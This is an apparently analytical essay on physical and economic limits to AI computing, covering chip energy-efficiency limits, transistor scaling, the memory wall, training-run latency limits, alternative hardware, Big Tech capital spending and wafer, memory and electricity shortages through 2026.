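The range for *N* starts from a published circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers, which takes roughly 300 transistors. In practice, about a tenth of a circuit's transistors switch at each tick, which gives the low end of 30. Control circuits could need ten times as many transistors as the multiplier, which gives the high end of 3,000 if they all switch. Real chips are much further from the ideal. Even if only a third of the H100's 80 billion transistors serve its 16-bit arithmetic, the chip uses about 49,000 transistors for each operation it performs per tick, ten times as many as a bare 16-bit multiplier would need.

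Voltage matters most because the wire term depends on its square. In theory, a transistor can switch at 36 millivolts. But at that voltage the "on" current is only about four times the "off" current (10^(36/60)), and Ho and colleagues expect the necessary error correction to cancel the energy savings. Other researchers found that a multiplier circuit used the least energy at around 0.2 volts. Below that, it ran so slowly that the extra energy lost to leakage exceeded the energy saved by lowering the voltage.

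The wires offer less room for improvement. Their capacitance per metre has stayed about the same since at least 2007, and better insulation between them could lower it by a factor of four at most. Thinner wires have more resistance, so they carry signals more slowly.

If every quantity is set to the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, switching takes 5.2 × 10^-17 joules per FLOP and the wires take 5.5 × 10^-17, which would allow 9 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. When Ho and colleagues drew random values from all the ranges, the average on a logarithmic scale was lower, at 4.7 × 10^15, because in most draws one of the two energies made up most of the total. The standard deviation was 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five either way. It depends on how wide they made the ranges, so it measures their uncertainty rather than an observed error.

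In 2023 this limit was about 200 times the efficiency of an H100, which does about 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues assumed that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so the 4-bit limit corresponds to a sixteenth as many 16-bit operations, or 2.9 × 10^14 per joule.

The model covers only digital chips that represent data as electric charge, discard the energy after each switch and keep memory separate from the processor. It excludes analog circuits, optical links, reversible logic, computing inside memory and engineered materials such as carbon nanotubes, any of which could exceed the limit. But a real silicon chip would fall short of the limit, because the model counts only the wires within an arithmetic unit and ignores moving data to and from memory, which uses far more energy.

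### The gap in 2026

Nvidia says its newest chip, Rubin, does 35 × 10^15 4-bit floating-point operations per second, and advertises a higher figure for data that contain many zeros. AgentWiki lists two power settings for the chip, about 1.8 and 2.3 kilowatts. These are consistent with Nvidia's figure of 40,000 Rubin chips for a 100-megawatt data centre, which is 2.5 kilowatts per chip including the power used by everything else in the data centre. At 2.3 kilowatts, Rubin does about 1.5 × 10^13 4-bit operations per joule, and the limit is about 310 times higher.

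The initial gap of about 200 and the gap of 310 three years later are measured at different precisions, so they don't show that efficiency fell. At 16 bits, Rubin is about 170 times below the limit at the higher power setting and 130 times below it at the lower one. That makes it only 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, which came out in 2022. Efficiency rose more at 8 bits. gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026) cites figures from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis showing that 8-bit operations per watt rose 47% from the H100's generation to Blackwell and 83% from Blackwell to Rubin, or 2.7 times in all. Much of the recent progress therefore came from devoting more of the chip to low-precision arithmetic.

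The 2.7-fold gain took about four years, which is a doubling every 2.8 years. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years, and its more recent *AI energy use* gives the same rate. The table shows when Rubin's successors would reach the limit at each pace.

| Limit (4-bit FLOP per joule) | Doublings left | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 2.8 years |
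|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4 × 10^14 (one standard deviation lower) | 6 | 2038 | 2043 |
| 4.7 × 10^15 (central estimate) | 8.3 | 2043 | 2049 |
| 2.4 × 10^16 (one standard deviation higher) | 10.6 | 2047 | 2056 |

Progress would probably slow before these dates, since the last improvements are likely to be the hardest. At 8 bits, the central limit is nine doublings short of what the Landauer limit would allow for an efficient conventional multiplier.

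Silicon could nevertheless become efficient enough to rival a brain, at least in arithmetic, which is all these figures cover. At the central limit, 20 watts would support about 9 × 10^16 4-bit operations per second, or a quarter as many at 8 bits, the precision that Carlsmith guessed would be enough. The 8-bit rate is more than 20 times the 10^15 FLOP/s taken as one brain-equivalent. Rubin needs about 130 watts to supply one brain-equivalent, so reaching 20 watts would take 2.7 more doublings of efficiency, or five to eight years at the rates in the table. If a brain-equivalent is 10^17 FLOP/s, the machine would need 85 watts even at the limit, and if it is 10^21, 850 kilowatts.

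The limit also sets a minimum price for computing. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules, enough for about 10^22 16-bit FLOP at the central estimate of the limit. An H100 that cost $30,000 and used $3,000 of electricity running at full speed for five years would do about 5 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. So even if chips became free, computing could get only about 2,000 times cheaper unless electricity got cheaper too.

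### Where transistor shrinking stands

Names such as "3 nanometres" no longer give the size of any part of a transistor. In a 3-nanometre process, the distance between gates, called the gate pitch, is about 48 nanometres. The industry's 2022 roadmap, which Ho and colleagues cite, projects that it will fall only to 38 nanometres by 2037. If transistors shrank by that ratio in both length and width, 1.6 times as many would fit in the same area. Moore's law at its usual pace would give 180 times as many over the same 15 years.

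The roadmap also forecasts a voltage of 0.6 volts and no reduction in wire capacitance. With those values and 300 switches per FLOP, the model gives 2.4 × 10^14 4-bit FLOP per joule in 2037, only 16 times Rubin's efficiency. That is four doublings in eleven years, close to the slower rate in the table. Reaching the central limit would require gates about 10 nanometres apart, a voltage near a quarter of a volt and wires with a third of today's capacitance, and nobody has a manufacturing process that combines all three.

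Chipmakers are still making progress in small steps. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, began volume production of its 2-nanometre process in late 2025. The gate in these transistors surrounds the channel on all sides, which controls leakage better than a fin-based design does. According to TSMC, the new process fits about 15% more transistors into the same area than its 3-nanometre process and uses 25 to 30% less power at the same speed.

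Chipmakers can also print finer patterns. The smallest feature a lithography machine can print is roughly a third of the light's wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The newest machines from the Dutch company ASML keep the wavelength at 13.5 nanometres but raise the aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, which shrinks the smallest feature from about 13 nanometres to 8. However, these machines expose only half as much area at a time. A chip the size of the H100 no longer fits in one exposure, so designers would have to split it or join two exposures precisely.

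Engineers can also stack transistors. CMOS logic uses two kinds of transistor side by side, and putting one on top of the other could nearly halve the area of a circuit, though stacking two layers gives only one doubling of density. Intel, Samsung and TSMC all presented working stacked devices in late 2023, with gate pitches of 45 to 60 nanometres. These were laboratory demonstrations, and they did not show that billions of the devices could be made reliably.

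A product can also gain transistors by using a bigger package. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* reports that Rubin has 336 billion transistors, 4.2 times as many as the H100. That increase over four years matches Moore's law almost exactly, but Rubin has two large pieces of silicon where the H100 has one, so about one of the two doublings came from adding silicon.

### The memory wall

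A processor has to wait for data to arrive from memory before it can compute with it. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) report that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while the rate at which they could read memory rose only 17-fold. Engineers call this growing gap the memory wall. Epoch AI found the same pattern in its wider set of AI chips.

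High-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips beside the processor, has helped. One stack could deliver 128 gigabytes per second in 2013 and can deliver 2,048 in 2026, a doubling every three and a quarter years. But the memory chips in the stack are improving slowly. Quadrupling the number of bits on one chip used to take three to six years, but Ma and Patterson expect the latest quadrupling, which began in 2014, to take more than ten. Olin-Ammentorp notes that the fast memory built into processors has nearly stopped shrinking.

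An H100 has to do about 590 8-bit operations for every byte it reads from memory to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. Rubin has to do over 900, by Nvidia's figures. Generating text takes only about two operations per parameter read for each user, so an H100 would have to serve about 300 users at once to use its full speed, and Rubin more than 450.

Batching lets a chip read the parameters once for many users, but each user still needs a separate key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for all the text so far. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate that Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and that one user with 128,000 tokens of text adds 43 gigabytes. The caches for four such users take up more memory than the model, and the chip must read each user's cache again for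 every new token.

Better software can shrink the cache. Llama 3 does this by letting groups of its internal units share stored values. The older GPT-3, which lacks this feature, would need 618 gigabytes for the same length of text, though it has only two and a half times as many parameters. DeepSeek's models compress the cache further. Such changes have repeatedly eased the memory wall, but users' demand for longer texts has grown faster.

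Moving data also uses more energy than computing with it. In the figures that Ho and colleagues collected, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while sending a single bit across the chip takes 0.6 picojoules and fetching one from main memory takes about 5 picojoules. Fetching a 16-bit number thus takes about 80 picojoules, over 500 times as much as one operation on it. Patel and Singh, working from older measurements, put this ratio at 100 to 1,000. A chip can approach the arithmetic limit only if it uses each number many times after fetching it.

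None of this prevents people from buying more memory. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips shipped since 2022 can together read 70 million terabytes per second and that this total is growing 4.1-fold a year. The memory wall makes each chip less useful than its peak speed suggests, but the total can keep growing for as long as somebody pays for it. (A later section covers the shortage of memory chips.)

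### Spreading one training run over many chips

Chips that train one model must keep exchanging results, unlike chips that answer separate users, which can work independently. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how large a three-month training run could get before this exchange became the bottleneck. They found that with H100s and ordinary methods, chips start to sit idle when a run exceeds about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, and that beyond about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, no number of chips could finish the run in three months.

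The lower figure comes from bandwidth, the amount of data that can move per second. Suppose each chip handles a cube-shaped block of a large multiplication, with *d* numbers along each side. It does *d*³ multiplications and exchanges about *d*² numbers with its neighbours. Spreading the same work over eight times as many chips halves *d*, so each chip does an eighth of the work but exchanges a quarter as much data. With enough chips, communication takes longer than arithmetic.

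The higher figure comes from latency, the delay before a result arrives however little data it contains. Two parts of training must happen in sequence. The data pass through the model's layers one after another, and the model must finish updating its parameters before it starts on the next batch of text. The calculation goes like this:

1. A model with *P* parameters trains on about 20*P* tokens, in batches of *b* tokens, so it needs 20*P*/*b* updates.
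2. Each update passes forwards and backwards through *L* blocks of layers, with two multiplications per block in each direction, or 4*L* in all.
3. Each multiplication takes at least a time *t*, for starting the calculation and sending the result. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use 9 microseconds.
4. The whole run therefore takes at least 80*PLt*/*b*.

With 100 blocks and batches of 4 million tokens, a three-month run can train a model with at most about 440 trillion parameters. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that takes 2 × 10^31 FLOP. The maximum compute grows with the square of both the batch size and the training time, so batches ten times as large would raise it a hundredfold.

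Larger batches eventually stop helping, because a model gains little from averaging over more text before each update. Researchers disagree about how quickly the useful batch size rises as models grow, and the point at which chips start to idle depends more on this rate than on hardware. Under a cautious assumption, that point is 2 × 10^28 FLOP. With the faster growth that DeepSeek's researchers reported, it is 3 × 10^33 FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic.

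Hardware has improved since 2024. The calculation assumes servers in which eight H100s share fast links, each at 0.9 terabytes per second. Nvidia now links 72 Rubin chips at 3 terabytes per second each. Each Rubin chip also does about nine times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, which offsets some of the benefit, but in the model, larger groups of closely linked chips help. In the most favourable case Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered with finite bandwidth, all chips have fast links and every delay is ten times shorter. Chips would then start to idle only at 5 × 10^31 FLOP, though either improvement alone would achieve much less.

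The largest training run in Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4's at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is one-fortieth of the size at which chips would begin to idle. If runs grew fivefold a year from July 2025, they would reach that size around the end of 2027 and the latency limit in about 2032. But at 2024 rental prices a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars, so runs may well become too expensive to keep growing before they reach the latency limit.

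For present workloads, faster networks already bring diminishing returns in some cases. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026) uses records of real programs, including training on 128 and 4,096 GPUs, to predict how different networks would change running times. Raising the bandwidth above 800 gigabits per second helped little. Delays mattered more when the modeled system was spread across different cities, which makes it harder to get around a local power shortage by splitting one run among distant sites.

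### Ways around the limits

Stacking memory directly on top of the processor shortens the distance data must travel. Ma and Patterson of Google estimate that putting computing circuits in the bottom layer of a memory stack would cut the power for moving data by a factor of two to three. Wider custom connections could also raise bandwidth. The main problem is heat, because a stack has less surface through which to lose it. A slower clock would reduce the heat, and would be acceptable for generating text, which needs little arithmetic.

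Chips can avoid external memory if they hold the whole model in their own fast memory. Cerebras and Groq built such chips, but language models became too large for them, and both companies later had to add external memory. According to Hashrate Index, the Groq 3 chip, which Nvidia now sells for use alongside Rubin, reads its memory at about 80 terabytes per second, four times Rubin's speed. It holds only about 500 megabytes, so a model of 140 gigabytes would need 280 chips.

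**Optical links.** Light carries data over long distances with less loss than copper wires do. Nvidia already sells a network switch with optical parts in the same package as the chip. These parts make communication more efficient but don't change how the arithmetic is done. Chips that compute with light are much less mature. Patel and Singh judge that neither these chips nor neuromorphic chips are ready for use with the largest models.

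Samsung, SK Hynix and UPMEM have all built memory chips that contain small processors, an approach called computing in memory. Ma and Patterson put the chips' bandwidth per watt at five to ten times that of standard memory. Patel and Singh call the approach the most promising near-term answer to the memory wall. Ma and Patterson disagree, at least for data centres, because programmers would have to cut a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that hardly interact. They prefer processors on a separate chip close to the memory, which give a smaller gain of two to five times but can work with pieces of 16 to 32 gigabytes. Their argument seems stronger for large models, since it draws on their experience of programming such chips. They think computing in memory could work for phones, which run smaller models for one user.

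**Neuromorphic chips** imitate neurons that stay inactive until a spike arrives, which saves energy when most of them are inactive. Intel's Hala Point, a 2024 research machine, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws up to 2,600 watts. That is about 1% of a brain's neurons and at most about 0.1% of its synapses, for up to 130 times the power. Its neurons can run faster than biological ones, so this is not a fair comparison of work per joule, but it does show that copying the brain's style of computing doesn't by itself bring the brain's efficiency. Olin-Ammentorp argues that the field should work on dense memory and on learning during use instead of competing on the energy of single operations, which large companies are already reducing quickly.

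**Thermodynamic chips.** An ordinary chip spends energy to overcome random thermal motion. A thermodynamic chip would use that motion for part of the computation, by settling into states that represent the answer. Whitelam (2025), in *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent*, estimates that such a device could classify handwritten digits with less than a ten-millionth of the energy a digital computer uses. In a digital simulation, a device with 74 units recognised 92% of the digits, compared with 97% for the small neural network it was imitating. Hardware built so far is even smaller. A prototype from the company Normal Computing has eight coupled circuits and can invert eight-by-eight matrices. Nobody has yet measured the estimated energy saving on a physical device, and moving data in and out could use enough energy to cancel much of it.

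**Reversible chips.** Suddenly charging a wire of total capacitance *C* to a voltage *V* wastes ½*CV*² of energy as heat, whatever the wire's resistance *R*. Charging it gradually over a time *τ* wastes only about (*RC*/*τ*)*CV*². If *τ* is 20 times *RC*, the loss is a tenth as large, and the circuit can return the rest of the energy to the power supply. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing reported that a test chip had recovered part of its energy in this way. A full processor would need power supplies whose voltages rise and fall in step with every gate, and Ho and colleagues point out that designers would have to rework the circuits so that signals arrive together. The processor would also need more silicon to make up for its lower speed. That could become worthwhile if chips get cheap compared with electricity, which they are not yet.

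Stacked memory and optical links are the only two of these approaches that large AI systems already use, and both improve silicon chips without replacing them.

### Why quantum computers are no general replacement

A quantum computer stores data in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. A group of qubits can represent a vast number of possibilities at once, but measuring *n* qubits gives only *n* ordinary bits. An algorithm therefore gains an advantage only if it can make the wrong answers cancel out before the measurement. Researchers know how to do this for some problems, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules, but they know of no comparable speed-up for most everyday computing, including training large language models. Training one would also require loading trillions of tokens into the machine.

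Grover's algorithm, the best quantum method for searching through *N* possibilities, takes only about √*N* steps. But each step is slow because qubits make frequent errors that the machine must keep correcting. Suppose a quantum computer could do 100,000 corrected steps per second and an ordinary chip could test 10^15 possibilities per second. The quantum computer would be faster only on searches that take longer than 28 hours. Against 100,000 such chips working in parallel, it would be faster only on searches that take longer than about 300 years.

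## Economic and supply records: money, factories, memory and electricity

Chipmakers have kept improving chips by spending ever more on factories and research. Under Rock's law, a rule of thumb named after the investor Arthur Rock, the price of a leading chip factory doubles every four years. Over 20 years, the price rises 32-fold, while the number of transistors on a chip rises about a thousandfold at the pace of Moore's law. If the factory makes the same number of chips, its cost per transistor therefore falls to about a thirtieth of what it was.

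The price of chip factories may now be rising more slowly than a doubling every four years. In 2015 Samsung began building a plant in South Korea for about $14 billion. At that rate, the price would have reached $67 billion by 2024. That year TSMC planned three factories in Arizona for $65 billion in total, or about $22 billion each. Plants differ in size, so this is only a rough check. Few companies can afford even $22 billion, and Samsung and Intel are TSMC's only competitors in making the most advanced processors.

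### How many researchers Moore's law takes

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it takes to keep Moore's law going. They defined

research productivity = growth rate of transistors per chip / effective number of researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" treats the growth rate of the number of transistors on a chip as constant since 1971, because a doubling every two years fits the record well. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing the total research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip equipment by the average income of American men with a university degree. This estimate rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity halved about every ten years.

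The factor of 18 depends on which research is included. Bloom and colleagues get 8 if they weight each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, and 26 with a broader definition. Counting only Intel gives 347, but Intel did 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so its growth is a poor guide to the total. If the data miss some research from the early years, the true rise was smaller. Some of the later spending also went into saving energy, which transistor counts don't measure.

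Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes a more basic objection, that constant exponential growth is an odd standard for judging researchers. At one doubling every two years, chips in 2014 had about 3 million times as many transistors as in 1971, so doubling the count again meant adding about 3 million times as many. Measured by transistors added, each researcher achieved about 160,000 times as much as in 1971. Both calculations are correct, but the argument that computers will overtake brains relies on exponential growth, and sustaining that growth did take many times more research. An industry that has to double its research every decade needs fast-growing revenue to pay for it, and most of TSMC's revenue growth now comes from AI.

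### Spending overtakes cash flow

The American companies Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and Alphabet (Google's parent) pay for much of the AI buildout. Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business generates before any investment. Capital expenditure is what the company spends on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, and free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure.

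In June 2026 Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to the companies' financial filings from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capital expenditure had grown about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. If both trends continued, capital expenditure would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Changing the start date of the cash-flow trend moved the crossing one quarter earlier or later.

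The five companies' capital expenditure overtook their cash flow when projected. Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, reports that they spent $556.9 billion on capital expenditure in the first nine months of 2026 and generated $542.9 billion in cash flow. A year earlier they had a surplus of $143.5 billion. Cash flow grew 29%, faster than the trend, but capital expenditure doubled.

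The dates for individual companies were less accurate. The table compares them with results from *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (Murugaboopathy, Khaleej Times, 2026) and *Tech earnings point to a broader AI trade* (UBS, 2026).

| Company | Projected crossing | Results by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already past | Spent 174% of its cash flow in the year to May 2026 |
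| Amazon | Mid-2026 | Spent $75.9 billion in the third quarter and generated $42.4 billion |
| Alphabet | Early 2027 | First negative free cash flow in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | Free cash flow down 91% in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | Still buying back its own shares |

Alphabet's crossing came three quarters early. Its free cash flow the next quarter was minus $9.07 billion, while analysts had expected minus $36 million, according to UA.News' *Alphabet reports $9.07 billion negative free cash flow*.

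A company can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit, because it pays for a data centre at once but spreads the cost over several years in its accounts. In June all five were still increasingly profitable, but they can no longer pay for further growth in spending out of their own cash flow.

### Where the rest of the money comes from

The companies first cut what they give shareholders, spending $13.6 billion on share buybacks in the first nine months of 2026, down 83% from a year earlier. They have also borrowed heavily. FactSet (2026) calculates that their new debt rose from 9% of capital expenditure in the 2024 financial year to 32% in the twelve months to mid-2026. The Standard's *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high* reports that the five companies had sold over $370 billion of bonds in 2026 by early November, about a fifth of all bonds sold by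 American companies with good credit ratings.

They are also selling shares. Alphabet raised $84.75 billion in June 2026, though about $40 billion of that was mainly to cover taxes on employees' shares. Meta plans to raise $97.5 billion, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). The five companies have also signed leases worth about $820 billion that don't yet appear as debts in their accounts, mostly for data centres that other companies are building.

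So far investors have supplied the money, but some now want a higher return. *KI-Anleihen* (2026), a German article on a report by the rating agency Fitch, cites a Meta bond that matures in 2056. In early November it paid 2.2 percentage points more than American government bonds, about 0.9 points more than a comparable Meta bond had paid in April. Four of the five companies still have little debt compared with their earnings. The exception is Oracle, whose rating is now one step above speculative grade.

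How long chips remain useful also affects how much growth companies can afford. Processors and servers make up about 60% of capital expenditure, up from 43% in 2022. A company whose chips last six years has to replace a sixth of them each year to keep its capacity, or a third if they last only three years. Companies currently assume their chips will last five to six years. FactSet finds support for this in the rental and resale prices of older Nvidia chips, which have held up well, though partly because of the general shortage of computing.

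### How long spending could grow at this rate

As calculated in an earlier section, new computing capacity can keep growing 2.5-fold a year only if spending on chips grows about 68% a year. The five companies' capital expenditure has been growing at almost the same rate, 70% a year. Analysts expect them to spend $772 billion in 2026, or 0.67% of world output of $115 trillion. The table shows the first year in which their spending would exceed each of three shares of world output, if world output grows 5% a year in dollars.

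| Share of world output | Spending grows 70% a year | 35% a year | 23% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| 5% | 2031 | 2034 | 2039 |
| 10% | 2032 | 2037 | 2044 |

Some of this spending has nothing to do with AI, and other companies also build AI data centres. Epoch AI put total capital expenditure on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year in 2026. Starting from that figure, spending would pass 5% of world output a year earlier, in 2030.

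The world puts roughly a quarter of its output into investment of every kind, including housing, roads and factories. If five companies spent 10% of output, they would be making about 40% of all investment. In 2031 they would spend $11 trillion, but their cash flow would supply only about $2 trillion if it kept growing 23% a year, so they would have to raise most of the money from outside. The 70% trend will therefore almost certainly end within about five years, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

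Forecasts that the rise in spending would end sooner have so far been too pessimistic. In January 2026 analysts expected the five companies to spend $485 billion that year, and by July they expected $730 billion. Fitch now expects AI spending to peak in 2027. In July, FactSet expected spending to grow fastest in 2026 and keep rising through 2028.

### Wafers and memory

Money buys more computing only if factories can make the chips. In 2026 nearly all the main AI chips are moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which until then was mostly used to make chips for phones and PCs. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, estimate that AI will take just under 60% of the process's output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They expect TSMC to run the production lines for this process above their rated capacity in the second half of 2026.

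TSMC can't quickly add capacity because it has run out of cleanroom, the dust-free factory space where the machines stand, and has to build more before it can install equipment. Chiam and colleagues expect supply to fall short of demand for two years. Building in a new location can take longer. TSMC started building its first Arizona factory in 2021, and volume production began in late 2024. The company also reacted late. AI spending took off in 2023, but TSMC's capital expenditure didn't exceed its earlier peak until 2025.

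Until new factories open, AI companies can get more wafers only by taking them from other customers. If phone makers gave up a quarter of their 3-nanometre wafers in 2026, TSMC could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Each chip is equivalent to about nine H100s, so together they would add about a fifth to the world's computing stock of mid-2026. But they would also need high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce.

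High-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, and the newest type takes nearly four times as much. When memory makers produce more of it, they can make much less memory for phones, PCs and servers. The resulting shortage has raised the price of ordinary memory so much that it is now about as profitable as high-bandwidth memory, or more so. Memory makers therefore have less reason to switch to high-bandwidth memory, and AI companies will probably have to pay them more to do so.

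Weak phone and PC sales would add little to the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Chiam and colleagues expect consumer electronics makers to ship 10 to 15% fewer devices as memory prices rise. A 10% drop would free only about 3% of the world's memory supply. A 25% drop would free 7%. Measured in bits, that is nearly 80% of this year's demand for high-bandwidth memory, but the freed supply would be simpler chips that aren't suited to the same use.

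The industry depends on very few firms. TSMC makes the leading AI processors for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. If a fire, earthquake or war stopped TSMC's factories in Taiwan, the world would lose most of its supply of new AI chips, and no other company could replace it within a few years.

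### Electricity

AI data centres together have a power capacity of tens of gigawatts, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Individual companies' needs are growing quickly. OpenAI used data centres with a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and it expects to have more than 10 gigawatts in 2027.

Power plants are fairly cheap compared with the chips they supply. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a 2024 analysis by Epoch AI, estimates the cost of powering an H100, which needs about 1.7 kilowatts including cooling and supporting equipment. A gas plant costs about $900 per kilowatt to build, or $2,500 with carbon capture, so the capacity for one chip costs about $1,500 to $4,000. Running the plant adds about $2,000 per chip, which brings the total to at most 20% of the chip's $30,000 price. The analysis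 projected that this share would rise to 40% by 2030, because newer chips would draw twice as much power per dollar of their price.

The main problem is how long it takes to connect to the grid. In 2024 the average wait for a new American power plant to get permission to connect was about five years. A new transmission line took about ten years, and a transformer could take up to two years to arrive. Yet according to Epoch AI, companies now build the largest AI data centres in under two years. A company that already has a site with permits and a large grid connection therefore has an advantage that competitors can't quickly buy.

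Some companies avoid the wait by getting power on site. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build. xAI ran its first Colossus data centre in Memphis partly on mobile gas turbines. Amazon bought a Pennsylvania campus next to a nuclear plant and signed a contract for up to 960 megawatts, but two utilities tried to limit it to 300, arguing that Amazon would avoid paying its share of grid costs. Local opposition could become a bigger obstacle. Fitch warns that stricter rules could delay projects in Texas, Georgia and Ohio, which together have more than half of all planned American data-centre capacity.

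### Which shortage matters most

In 2023 and 2024 the main shortage was in packaging, the step that joins processors and high-bandwidth memory into a finished chip. TSMC responded by more than doubling its packaging capacity during 2024, and other firms now do some of the packaging. Attention then turned to electricity. By March 2026 Chiam and colleagues thought packaging was becoming less of a problem and the supply of wafers and memory was now the tightest limit.

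Sources disagree about the main bottleneck. A Stanford course page identifies energy as the scarcest input because its capacity grows only 15% a year, compared with 45% for chip production. The Information reports the view that capital is the main bottleneck, since a gigawatt of AI data centres can cost $50 billion.

The evidence from 2026 best fits a shortage of chips. Slow growth in total energy supply doesn't show that energy is the tightest limit, because AI can take a larger share of it. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in a year. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, which would fit a shortage of either chips or power, since both limit how many chips can run. But if large numbers of chips were idle for lack of electricity, buyers would have little reason to bid up the price of memory or order enough chips to fill every production line at TSMC. Investors are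 also still willing to lend. In mid-2026 Amazon received orders for 2.5 times as many bonds as it was selling, down from 3.2 times in March.

The tightest limit can also differ between places and companies. One cloud company may have no site for the many chips it has ordered, while another has a powered site but can't get chips. When one shortage eases, growth continues only until another shortage limits it.

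### A forecast for 2030, checked after two years

In August 2024 Epoch AI asked whether the compute used for the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. The largest runs at the time used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Six years of fourfold growth would multiply that by 4^6, or about 4,000, giving 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow and concluded that a run of this size would probably be feasible.

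| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | What the range assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 2 to 45 gigawatts for one run, spread over many sites |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for training |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens |
| Delays between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | Steps that must happen in sequence |

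Epoch AI based its electricity estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1, which took 4 × 10^25 FLOP and 27 megawatts to train. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again and runs to last three times as long, which together would cut the power needed by a factor of 24. The run would then need about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI forecast that all American AI data centres would have 30 gigawatts in 2030, up from about 3 at the end of 2023, and thought the largest company could use 8 gigawatts for one run.

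Power capacity has since grown faster than Epoch AI forecast. Epoch AI later reported that outside analysts expect OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Together, the two companies would have more than a third of what Epoch AI had forecast for the whole American industry in 2030, though some of their capacity may be outside the United States. Epoch AI had called its power estimates conservative because it assumed that supply would not expand beyond what utilities and independent analysts already forecast.

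The supply of chips is also ahead of schedule. Epoch AI calculated that the run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one company could get a fifth of the world's supply, the world would need about 100 million by 2030. The world had about 31 million by the middle of 2026, and if the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 100 million in late 2027.

But the forecast was wrong about which part of chip production would run short. Epoch AI expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit production and wafers to be sufficient, with about a fifth of leading-edge output going to AI chips. AI now takes about three times that share of TSMC's 3-nanometre output, though the forecast also covered an older process. AI companies have therefore already used up much of the capacity they could take from phones, and future growth will depend more on new factories.

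Training runs are on course to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030. Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, ten times the largest runs of the year before, and threefold growth a year from there would be enough. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's cautious estimate, H100s start to sit idle in runs a tenth the size of the 2030 one. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the 6 gigawatts of data centres for the 2030 run would cost $300 billion.

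### Growth by taking a larger share

The leading AI developers' computing has been growing faster than the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. The leading developers could outpace the supply because they use only part of it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20% of all operating AI chips. Including xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta, the share was probably under half. The rest ran smaller developers' models, recommended posts and advertisements, generated images and did scientific work.

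A company can't increase its share of the world's computing forever. Epoch AI gives the example of two developers that together start with 20% of the world's computing and quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the total. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, which is closer to the recent rate, they reach 80% in three years.

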